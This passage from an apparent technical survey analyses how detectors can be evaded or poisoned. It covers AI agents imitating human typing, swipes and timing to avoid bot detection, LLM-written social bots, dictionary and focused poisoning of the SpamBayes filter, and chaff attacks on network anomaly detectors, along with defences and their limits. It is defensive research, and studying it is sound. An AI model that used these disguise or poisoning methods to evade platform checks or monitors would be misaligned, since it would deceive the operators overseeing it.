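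*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent that did send its input by another route. It used released detectors from two other studies, one of them by Wang and colleagues, rather than the July detectors. These caught the agent every time when it did not imitate human behaviour, so changing the route was not enough by itself. When the agent also imitated human typing and mouse movement, none of them detected it. The timing between its actions still partly distinguished it from people. When a new field appeared on a form, the agent took between 3.3 and 4.2 seconds to respond, while people took between 2.2 and 9.0 seconds. That comparison rests on only five agent sessions and six human ones.

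### What imitation costs the imitator

Adding harmless content to malware has almost no downside for its author, but imitating human behaviour can make an agent worse at its task. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this drawback in agents that operate phones, in *Turing Test on Screen*. They recorded people of different ages and several AI agents using 21 apps. Undisguised agents swiped in straight lines, held each tap for almost no time, and left gaps of 5 to 80 seconds between actions while the model computed. Classifiers identified these agents almost without error.

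The shape of a swipe was the easiest feature to disguise. In social media apps, single measures of shape had identified agents with about 99% accuracy. When agents imitated human swipes, the accuracy of most of these measures fell to between 55% and 69%, where 50% is chance. But a classifier that combined 24 features of each swipe was still 94.5% accurate against the disguise that lowered its accuracy most.

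Two differences between agents and people were hard to remove without harming the agent's work. Agents tap the centre of a button, and scattering the taps as people do would risk missing it. Agents also leave long gaps between actions. Filling these gaps with small meaningless actions made a simple timing test almost useless, but those actions sometimes changed what was on the screen, so the agent's plan no longer fitted. In trip-planning apps, a disguise that included them coincided with a fall in the success rate from 75% to 15%.

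Zhu and colleagues want agents to pass as human. They argue that platforms that earn money from attention have a motive to block agents that skip advertisements, even agents working for legitimate users. Their example is Doubao Mobile Assistant, whose attempts to work across apps led WeChat and other platforms to restrict many accounts. An agent that imitates people is not necessarily harmful, so a platform can be wrong to block it even when the detector correctly classifies it as an agent.

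### The limit on any detector

The difference between an imperfect imitator's behaviour and that of people sets an exact statistical limit on how well any detector can tell them apart.

The total variation distance, *d*, measures how much imitators' behaviour differs statistically from people's. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible behaviours, between the probability that an imitator's session falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the two kinds of behaviour are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

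A detector flags some set of behaviours. Its hit rate is the probability that an imitator's session falls in that set, and its false alarm rate is the probability that a person's does. The gap between them cannot exceed the largest gap there is, so:

hit rate ≤ false alarm rate + *d*

If *d* is 0.05 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of human sessions, the detector can catch at most 6% of the imitators. More computing power or a better algorithm cannot raise this limit. An alarm multiplies the odds that a visitor is an imitator by at most 6, so if 1% of visitors are imitators, at least 94% of alarms will be false. Zhu and colleagues prove a related bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of difference.

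A detector's accuracy against real imitators gives a lower bound on *d*. In a test with equal numbers of people and agents, accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *d*)/2. If the test on disguised phone swipes was balanced in this way, its 94.5% accuracy means that *d* was at least 0.89.

The imitations in the November study were much closer to human behaviour. When Nilforushan and colleagues trained detectors on them, the detectors ranked a random imitation as more suspicious than a random human sample 68% of the time for typing and 72% for mouse movement. This ranking score was above 99% for earlier imitation tools. At a distance of *d*, the ranking score can be at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, so the new scores imply distances of at least 0.20 for typing and 0.25 for mouse movement. A better detector might show that the distances are larger.

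The distance also depends on what the site records. For a replayed human cursor path, *d* may be close to 0 if the detector uses only the path, but in the July study it was close to 1 once the detector also used the stream of device signals. Recording another feature can raise *d* or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

### Watching for longer

An operator who cannot measure more per session can watch more sessions. Over *n* independent sessions, the distance between an imitator's whole record and a person's can grow to as much as:

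1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* = 0.05, this comes to 0.92 after 50 sessions, so a disguise that is nearly perfect on a single visit may fail over a few weeks.

The formula gives a maximum, and how close the operator gets to it depends on the kind of flaw in the disguise. Suppose one imitator does something in 5% of its sessions that no person ever does. Another never does anything like that, but shows a common habit in 55% of its sessions, compared with 50% for people. Both have a distance of 0.05 per session. The table gives the share of each kind of imitator that the best detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of human accounts.

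| Sessions observed | Rare giveaway | Slightly too common habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Fifty sessions are nearly enough to identify an imitator when its flaw is a rare giveaway, but they are almost useless when the flaw is a habit. An operator does not know in advance which kind of flaw an imitator has, and so cannot rely on the figure of 0.92 as a forecast.

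Real sessions are also not independent. An imitator that keeps to one person's style may reveal little in its fiftieth session that it didn't reveal in its first. Observing a single visit for longer also soon stops helping. Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier stopped improving after about three minutes. But dependence can help the operator detect bots, because two visits with exactly the same cursor path are suspicious even if each would pass as human on its own.

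An adversary can also abandon each account before enough evidence builds up against it. The operator then has to work out which accounts belong together and combine the evidence from them. Accounts that rate or report together may be connected, but if the operator groups real people with them by mistake, the error affects the whole group at once.

### Imitation in network traffic

*IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of wider observation to detecting malicious network traffic. It relies on the fact that people who use the same service, such as a search engine, produce similar traffic even when they ask for different things. The detector groups similar behaviour using the size, timing and direction of data packets, but not their content, and takes the largest group as normal.

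One detector compares each connection with four norms: connections to the same service, connections to similar services on other servers, the client's use of that service, and the client's activity across all services. It raises an alarm if the connection departs too far from any of them. To avoid detection, an attacker who makes a malicious connection look like a normal search also has to make the infected computer use the network as other computers do.

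In one test, attackers with full knowledge of normal traffic copied its packet patterns, and the F1 score of the detector IDSMorph fell by less than 2 points. In another, they also copied observed interactions between legitimate users and services, and the score fell by less than 3 points. Sixteen other detectors lost more than 66 points in a set of evasion tests that included imitation of normal packets. The researchers say the simulated interactions still differed from the many-step exchanges of real users.

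Fu and colleagues name coordinated imitation across services as a remaining limitation. An attacker who also matched a client's behaviour from one service to the next could remove the evidence IDSMorph relies on. The method also needs harmless behaviour to form the largest group, and the researchers assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices. They also list sustained poisoning of the traffic as a weakness.

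A month-long trial in a research organisation produced even better figures, with every recorded attack caught and a precision of 99.99%, meaning that almost every alarm was real. A separate team chose the attacks and their timing without telling the defenders, but the trial did not specifically test imitation. It covered about 2.27 billion records, and less than 0.0005% of the traffic was malicious. If that share refers to records, the precision implies roughly one false alarm in two billion. The researchers point out that the rest of the traffic may have included other attacks, so the perfect detection rate applies only to recorded ones.

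### Social media accounts run by language models

Social media bots that pose as people have to write like them, which language models do well. Older bot detectors looked for repetitive or awkward posts, but an operator can now have a language model rewrite every post for almost nothing. Some researchers are building detectors specifically for accounts that use language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for example, combines the meaning of an account's text with patterns in its behaviour.

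*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested how well a detector could find bots without the text. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand, 43% of them bots. A detector that used features of the posts and profile descriptions, such as the number of links and hashtags, ranked a random bot above a random person 83.0% of the time. A detector that used the account's age, followers, activity, profile settings and name did so 97.7% of the time. Using both sets of features raised this only to 98.1%.

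Katyal then used a language model to simulate a bot operator. Editing the bots' posts to match human use of links, hashtags and capitals lowered the text detector's score on the test accounts from 84.2% to 78.5%. A harsher simulation, which changed the text features directly, lowered it to 46.6%, worse than guessing. The other detector's score did not change because neither simulation altered the features it used.

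Account history, like the information that mail relays add to an email, is harder to fake because someone else records it. An operator cannot change the opening date that the platform records for an account. But operators can buy old accounts, steal real ones or patiently build up new ones, and Katyal's simulations do not cover these methods.

The sample also makes the result look better than it would be on a platform today. The study counts account ages only up to the start of 2018, so its bots predate these language models. In the sample, 46% of the people had verified accounts, compared with 1% of the bots. Few ordinary users had that badge at the time, and platforms have since begun to sell it. A real person with a new account, few followers and an unfinished profile resembles the bots in this sample.

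Even here, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the real people in the sample. This estimate is based on the numbers of bots and people in the sample, the share of bots the detector caught (89.1%), and the share of flagged accounts that were bots (93.0%). If only 5% of a platform's accounts were bots, the same error rates would make slightly more than half of the flagged accounts human.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests overstate the performance of bot detectors because they draw training and test accounts at random from the same collection. It recommends training on older data and testing on newer data, or training on one platform and testing on another, and notes that detectors often fail under these conditions as bots adopt new personas. It also recommends looking for whole campaigns, for instance through bursts of simultaneous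 activity across many accounts.

Retraining a bot detector to keep it current can harm real users. Trustworthy labels are scarce, so some developers have the detector label new accounts and then train it on those labels. If it has wrongly flagged people who write or behave differently from the majority, retraining reinforces the error. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that this can suppress legitimate minority voices, and recommends sending uncertain cases to human reviewers instead of acting on a fixed threshold.

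## The SpamBayes filter: poisoning through ordinary mail

Retraining a classifier can harm its users even when every label in the training data is correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They added messages to its training data that any user would rightly have marked as spam. After retraining, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most people would have gained nothing by using it.

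The study assumes an organisation that filters mail for all its staff and retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail they receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers. Every attack message enters the training data labelled as spam. A spammer might want the filter to make so many mistakes that people switch it off and see the advertisements. A company bidding for a contract might want the customer's filter to block a rival's bid.

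### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of the headers. Robinson described the scoring method in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003), building on an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. The raw score of a token *w* is:

P(w) = b / (b + g)

Here *b* is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the token, and *g* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The score is the likelihood ratio *b*/*g* converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A ratio of 1 becomes 0.5, and a ratio of 19 becomes 0.95.

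Robinson wanted the filter to judge a message by its own characteristics, regardless of how much spam the recipient gets, so the formula treats spam and legitimate mail as equally common. SpamBayes therefore has no learned base rate that an attacker could lower, and poisoning has to change the ratios instead.

A token that has appeared in only one message, a spam, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. Robinson's remedy is to pull the scores of rare tokens towards a neutral value:

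f(w) = (s·x + n·P(w)) / (s + n)

In this formula, *n* is the number of training messages that contain the token, *x* is the score for a token the filter has never seen, and *s* is the weight given to *x*. With Robinson's suggested starting values, *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the token seen once in spam scores 0.75.

To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical technique for merging the results of several tests:

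H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

*F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each token used. Tokens typical of legitimate mail have scores near 0, and the logarithm of a number near 0 is large and negative, so a few of them can push *H* towards 0. Tokens typical of spam push *S* towards 0 in the same way. The final score *I* is close to 0 for clearly legitimate mail and close to 1 for clear spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Robinson acknowledges that the calculation wrongly assumes words occur independently, and calls the result an indicator rather than a true probability.

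If a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, *H* and *S* are both near 0 and the final score is near 0.5. Robinson's example is a friend who forwards a spam message during a conversation about spam. Anthony reports in *Background Reading*, the SpamBayes project's account of its methods, that people usually agreed that messages marked "unsure" were hard to classify. But an attacker can exploit the "unsure" category too. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked "unsure" nearly as bad as a blocked one, because users must either search through the uncertain mail or risk missing a legitimate message.

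### How correctly labelled mail does damage

Attack messages are correctly labelled as spam because they are spam. They therefore enter the training set whether an organisation retrains on all its mail or a user labels messages by hand. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes would make the attack harder, since the attacker would have to write messages that the current filter also misclassifies. Checking the labels would not help, and *SAGE* (2026) notes of such attacks in general that correctly labelled poison passes inspections that would immediately expose a false label.

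The damage occurs because SpamBayes counts a spam label as evidence against every word in the message, even though the person who marked it was judging the message as a whole.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker adds 100 spam messages that contain two ordinary words. The table leaves out smoothing.

| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam containing it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
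|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000, then 150 of 5,100 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Rare | 5 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000, then 100 of 5,100 | 0 | 0.95 |

The common word is still evidence that a message is legitimate, though weaker evidence than before. The rare word is now strong evidence of spam, because it appears in a hundred attack messages and only five legitimate ones. Five attack messages would have made the rare word neutral, while the common word would have needed 500. Smoothing hardly changes this, because the rare word has appeared in 105 messages by the end of the attack and the neutral starting value then has almost no weight. The rare word's smoothed score rises from 0.08 before the attack to 0.95 after it.

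The effect on a whole message depends on how many rare words it contains. A short legitimate message with ten informative words, five like the common word and five like the rare one, scores almost 0 before the attack. After the filter is retrained on attack messages containing all ten words, the score rises to about 0.86 and the filter marks the message "unsure". With six rare words and four common ones, the score rises to about 0.94 and the filter treats the message as spam.

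Rare words are often names or the vocabulary of a particular job. Paul Graham argued in 2002 that spammers could not exploit the words most typical of a person's legitimate mail, because those words differ for each recipient and a spammer cannot find them out. He was writing about spammers who add innocent words to get their own messages delivered. An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked does not need to know which words are typical of a recipient's mail if the attack messages can include nearly all of them.

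### The dictionary attack

Raising the score of one word has almost no effect on the scores of others, and a message's final score does not fall when one of its words becomes more suspicious. Nelson and colleagues therefore concluded that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include as many words as possible. Their dictionary attack uses a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words, or the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

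The researchers used mail from a public research collection of 92,189 messages, based partly on the email of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus the attack messages, then tested it on other mail. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in real messages. The researchers also simulated an attack containing every possible token, which quickly led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks had little effect on how the filter classified actual spam.

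The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack messages made up 2% of the training data, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. By the same proportions, the 101 messages would have contained roughly three quarters of all the tokens in the training data. The researchers argue that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens, but this is true only if nobody checks for unusually long mail, since an operator who did could hardly have missed the attack messages.

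In later experiments, the Berkeley group used a shorter list of the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this list caused the filter to misclassify 19% of legitimate mail, compared with 18% for the full English dictionary. At a rate of 2%, the attack emails built from the shorter list still contained 1.8 times as many tokens as the original mail.

### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular message can use far fewer words. In the example of the rival bid, the attacker might know the names of the competing company, its products and its employees, and perhaps the standard wording of a bid. The attacker sends spam containing these words before the bid arrives. When the filter retrains, it learns to treat the words as evidence of spam, and the rest of the recipient's mail is largely unaffected.

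Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using a filter trained on 5,000 others. They simulated incomplete knowledge by giving the attacker a fixed chance of guessing each word in the target. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

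Partial knowledge is enough because words in the attack messages usually become much more suspicious, while those left out become only slightly less so. In the worked example, the score of a word found in 500 spam and 50 legitimate messages, but not in the attack, drops only from 0.909 to 0.907.

The percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, each worth five percentage points. They also hide differences between messages. When the researchers looked closely at three targets after an attack, the filter had marked one as spam and one as "unsure" but still let the third through. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes the same criticism of targeted poisoning research more generally, arguing that average success rates do not show how hard each target is to attack.

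### Rejecting messages that do harm

The first defence Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter trains on it. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares how many mistakes the two make on messages with known labels. If adding the message causes substantially more mistakes, the defender leaves it out of the training data.

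In the 2008 test, the researchers trained each small filter on 20 messages, tested it on 50 others, and averaged the results over five random samples. RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding an attack message made the small filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25, while adding an ordinary spam message made it misclassify at most 4.4 more. A cutoff between these figures separated the two groups, but a gap found in one small sample may not hold for other mail.

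In the Berkeley group's larger follow-up test, RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter's accuracy on legitimate messages fell from 97% to 95%, while the share of spam it identified rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because some of the rejected ordinary messages had made spam harder to identify. Training with RONI took about a hundred times as long, though the researchers had not optimised their implementation. They also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow the filter's learning.

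RONI failed against the focused attack. The target is a message that has not arrived yet, so the test messages may have little in common with it, and their classifications barely change. The follow-up test measured how often the target still reached the inbox when attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Reached the inbox, no defence | Reached the inbox, with RONI |
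|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. When the attacker knew more of the words, the attack messages resembled more of the other mail, so they did more measurable harm. Even then, about four in five target messages did not reach the inbox.

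*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) still lists RONI among the known defences. But RONI's weakness matters more than it did in 2008, because poisoning research now covers more kinds of attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how the research expanded from early attacks that degraded whole classifiers to include targeted attacks and backdoors.

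### Moving the thresholds

The second defence keeps the poisoned training data but changes the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If it raised them all equally, spam would still score higher than legitimate mail, and the operator could restore the filter by raising the thresholds.

To find the new thresholds, the defender trains a filter on half of the data and uses it to score the other half. For each possible threshold *t*, the defender then calculates:

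g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

The value *g* is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of *t*. It rises from nearly 0 when *t* is very low to nearly 1 when *t* is very high. Nelson and colleagues set the lower threshold where *g* was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

The adjusted filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, however large the dictionary attack, and marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". But even when attack messages were just 1% of the training data, it also marked almost all spam as "unsure". Users would no longer lose legitimate messages in the spam folder, but they would have to pick some of them out from among the spam marked "unsure". As the study's results section reports, this defence did not separate the two kinds of mail adequately, so the study's conclusion is too generous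 in calling both defences successful.

The worked example suggests one reason for the failure. The legitimate message's score rose from almost 0 to 0.86, but spam that already scored close to 1 could hardly rise. An attack of this kind pushes scores closer together at the top of the scale, leaving less room for a new threshold to separate spam from legitimate mail. The researchers tested this defence only against dictionary attacks.

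### Whether spammers used such attacks

People who worked on spam filters had been discussing poisoning for years. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter, and its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming reviewed this and other evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

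Graham-Cumming also tested a new attack that tried to get spam delivered by filling a filter's training data with spam messages that each contained one meaningless, unique word. Each message slightly lowered the share of spam containing any given real spam word, which weakened the evidence against that word. The focused attack has the same small side effect, making words left out of the attack slightly less suspicious. Graham-Cumming's attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. The Berkeley attacks needed far fewer because they relied on the much larger change in the scores of the words they included.

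Soon after the Berkeley study appeared, Justin Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, raised two objections on the SpamBayes mailing list. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) wrote that the attack was very similar to the one in that report and that spammers had not been seen using it in the four years since. Mason also asked how long the messages had to be and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learned from each. Mason thought RONI might still be worth adding against less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), a SpamBayes user, replied that they already did something similar by intuition when choosing training messages by hand.

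A limit on tokens would force a dictionary attacker to send many more messages. If the filter learned from at most 5,000 tokens per message, the attacker would have to divide the 90,000-word Usenet list among 18 messages. Giving every word as many appearances as in the original attack would then take about 1,800 messages instead of 101. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the Berkeley test collection were longer than 5,000 tokens, although the collection lacks many of the original attachments. The limit would not stop a focused attack, whose messages are about as long as ordinary mail. Splitting the list would also reduce the harm each message does on its own, making RONI less likely to detect the attack.

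Mason's observation was about what spammers did and does not show that the attack would fail. There is also a little evidence against the observation. One of the Berkeley researchers later published four real messages, dated between 2006 and 2010, that were strings of unrelated words and advertised nothing. They looked like dictionary or focused attacks, but the sender's purpose was unknown, and the researcher had not seen enough of them to poison a large commercial filter.

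*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) names other filters that have used the same learning method, including BogoFilter, the filter in the Thunderbird email program and the learning component of SpamAssassin. It warns that the effect on each depends on how it uses the learned score. SpamAssassin also applies hand-written rules, so poisoning would distort only part of its evidence. Filters that consider where a message came from also have evidence that the attacker's choice of words cannot change. At a large mail service that trains one filter on many people's mail, 1% of the training data would be far more than 101 messages. But an attacker there can also open accounts and report spam as "not spam", supplying false labels as well as messages.

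## Network traffic and bank payments: slow shifts in detectors that keep learning

SpamBayes learned from labelled mail, but many detectors have no labelled examples of the attacks they are meant to catch. These detectors, called anomaly detectors, instead learn what is normal from recent observations and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Because networks grow and their users change their habits, operators refit such a detector every week or two, or even after every observation. Whatever the old version let through then helps define what the new version treats as normal. An adversary can therefore shift the limit of what counts as normal by staying just inside it, usually to get something harmful accepted later.

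### Normal traffic on the Abilene network

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a target with traffic until it stops responding. Such a flood is hard to see on a large backbone network, where every link carries many flows at once. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that Lakhina and colleagues designed for this problem in 2004. The 2008 study used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 access points, where traffic volume on 54 links was recorded every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

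The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, as it does between day and night, so the 54 readings do not vary independently. PCA finds the combination of links that accounts for the most variation during the week, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, four such patterns captured most of the variation, and the detector treats any mixture of them as normal.

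For each new set of readings, the detector finds the closest mixture of the four patterns and measures the remainder, which is the part they cannot reproduce. If *y* is the set of readings, after subtracting the averages, and *Py* is the closest mixture, the detector raises an alarm when:

‖y − Py‖² > Q

The threshold *Q* depends on how large the remainders were in the training week.

A flood from one access point to another adds the same volume to every link on its route and nothing to the others. This rarely resembles the main patterns of normal traffic, so most of the flood ends up in the remainder. The share that does depends on the angle between the flood's pattern and the normal ones, falling from the whole flood at 90 degrees to half of it at 30 degrees. If nothing else contributes to the remainder, a flood 1.5 times the size needed to set off the alarm at 90 degrees escapes detection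 when the angle is below about 42 degrees.

### How extra traffic widens what counts as normal

To reduce the angle, the adversary sends useless traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the same route during the training week. PCA looks for variation, so chaff works by making the traffic fluctuate. Suppose a link's traffic alternates between 90 and 110 units, and the adversary can add 10 units on average:

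| Chaff added | Resulting readings | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90, 110 | 100 |
| 10 units all the time | 100, 120 | 100 |
| 20 units half the time, at random | 90, 110, 110, 130 | 200 |
| 20 units, only when the link is busy | 90, 130 | 400 |

Steady chaff has no effect, but concentrating the same volume in busy periods quadruples the variance. If traffic along the route varies enough, one of the main patterns PCA finds will be close to the route itself, and a flood along it will look like ordinary fluctuation.

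Rubinstein and colleagues found that the detector normally missed 4% of floods. When the adversary added chaff in proportion to how busy the link already was, raising traffic on the links along the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate. With 10% more traffic, the detector missed 24% of floods. Chaff added at random times was less effective. Using more than four patterns did not protect the detector.

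This adversary needs to know only how much traffic enters the network at one access point, and could learn that by taking over a router there. A longer study, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), also tested an adversary who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. When this adversary added 10% more traffic, the detector missed 38% of the floods, and with about 30% more it missed over 90%. The researchers included this case to find the limits of the method and considered such knowledge unrealistic. They also thought adding 30% would probably reveal the poisoning.

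The 2009 study simulated its floods, placing one on each of Abilene's 144 flows at each of 2,016 time points in a week, for about 290,000 cases. Every flood was the same size, although a volume that is extraordinary on a quiet flow may be unremarkable on a busy one. The researchers accepted this drawback because they mainly wanted to compare detectors, and the percentages are more reliable for comparing detectors than for forecasting results on a real network. They also chose the two weeks of data on which the ordinary detector missed the fewest floods, so a bad week does not explain its failure under poisoning.

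### The boiling frog

The adversary can also spread the chaff over several weeks. The researchers named this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly enough. In the first week, the adversary adds very little chaff. The operator removes the traffic the detector flagged and refits the detector on the rest, which includes most of the chaff. The refitted detector tolerates slightly more variation along the route, so the adversary can add more chaff in the second week without being noticed.

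In the 2008 study, traffic that grew by 5% a week for three weeks gave the adversary a 50% chance of getting a flood past the detector. If the increases compound, the links carry about 16% more traffic by the end, but each week's traffic differs only slightly from the week before.

The researchers tested this attack on artificial data, generated to resemble one real week and to stay stable from week to week. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently even without an attack. The researchers argued that stable traffic is the easiest case for a detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of weakness. Still, the 50% figure may not carry over to a real network, where natural changes could hide the chaff but could also undo the adversary's preparation. Because real traffic changes so much, an operator also cannot train the detector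 once on clean data and leave it alone.

### ANTIDOTE

The 2009 study proposed a replacement detector called ANTIDOTE, which measures variation in a way that a few extreme readings cannot dominate. Variance squares each reading's distance from the average, so large distances count heavily. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from the median reading. For data that follow a bell curve, multiplying this by 1.486 makes it comparable to a standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

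For example, nine readings run from 96 to 104 in steps of one. An adversary adds chaff in the two busiest periods, raising 103 to 130 and 104 to 140, which increases the average by 7%.

| Measure of spread | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 16.2 |
| Median absolute deviation × 1.486 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

ANTIDOTE looks for the patterns with the largest median absolute deviation. No quick exact method exists for finding them, so it searches a grid of possible directions and refines the best one. It also bases its threshold on a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the bell curve assumed by the original threshold, because very large remainders were too common in the Abilene data to fit a bell curve. ANTIDOTE fits the Laplace distribution with medians so that chaff has little effect on the threshold either.

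On clean data, ANTIDOTE's error rates were almost the same as the PCA detector's. Rubinstein and colleagues report that, under poisoning, ANTIDOTE limited the adversary's success much more effectively, excluded more of the contaminated data from training and protected nearly all flows. With moderate amounts of chaff, the PCA detector's performance approached that of random guessing. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the work, adds that ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false positive rate when poisoned.

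This protection depends on chaff affecting only a minority of the readings. An adversary who controls about half of them can move a median as far as they like, and one who controls fewer can still move it a little. The study's adversaries also expected an ordinary PCA detector and designed their chaff to increase variance. Someone who knew about ANTIDOTE might choose the chaff differently, for example by making smaller changes to many more readings.

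### How far an adversary can drag a moving centre

The Abilene experiments measured particular attacks. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculated the most that any attack of this kind could achieve against a simpler detector. That detector represents each observation, such as a request to a website, as a point. It averages its stored points to find a centre, and flags any new point more than a radius *r* from that centre. Accepted points go into the average, so the centre moves.

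To make the detector accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius, the adversary's best strategy is to send points just inside the radius in the direction of that request. If the detector stores *n* points, each such point moves the centre by *r*/*n*. The number of points the adversary needs depends on whether the detector discards old ones.

If it keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. Moving the centre by *D* radii then takes at least this many points:

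n × (e^D − 1)

A detector that keeps only a fixed number of points can follow changes in normal behaviour, but its centre never becomes harder to move. If each new point replaces an average or randomly chosen old one, the adversary needs:

n × D

Kloft and Laskov say that discarding the oldest point is just as insecure. The adversary's progress was still linear when they discarded the stored point closest to the new one, which seemed likely to preserve variety. The table shows the results of the two formulas for a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

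| Shift of the centre, in radii | Points needed if all data are kept | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the data protects a detector well against large shifts, but against small ones it is hardly safer than discarding some. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of real attack on web servers and found that the malicious requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacks needed only small shifts. In a test on real web traffic, with a detector that stored 250 points and discarded the closest one, the adversary had to replace at most 35% of the stored points, and none for some attacks.

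### The effect of honest traffic

These formulas assume that the adversary supplies every new point. On a real website, other visitors keep sending ordinary requests, which pull the centre back. Suppose the adversary supplies a share *v* of the new points. On average, each of the adversary's points moves the centre forward by 1/*n* radii. If the centre has already moved by *D* radii, an ordinary point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, because ordinary points are still scattered around the original centre. The centre stops moving when the two effects balance:

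v = (1 − v) × D, so D = v / (1 − v)

An adversary who supplies 5% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. A 10% share gives 0.11 radii, and moving the centre one full radius takes half of all traffic. The centre approaches its limit quickly. With 1,000 stored points and a 5% share, it covers half the distance after about 730 new requests, of which only about 36 come from the adversary. Once the centre is near its limit, continuing the attack gains very little, and the adversary needs a larger share to move it further.

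The same formula gives the share of traffic an adversary would need for each of the 20 real attacks, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. The highest figure was for an attack on Microsoft's web server software. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Sending that much traffic to a busy site would be expensive, as Kloft and Laskov point out, but it would cost almost nothing on a site with a few hundred visits a day. An operator can also keep *v* small by limiting how much any one visitor contributes to training.

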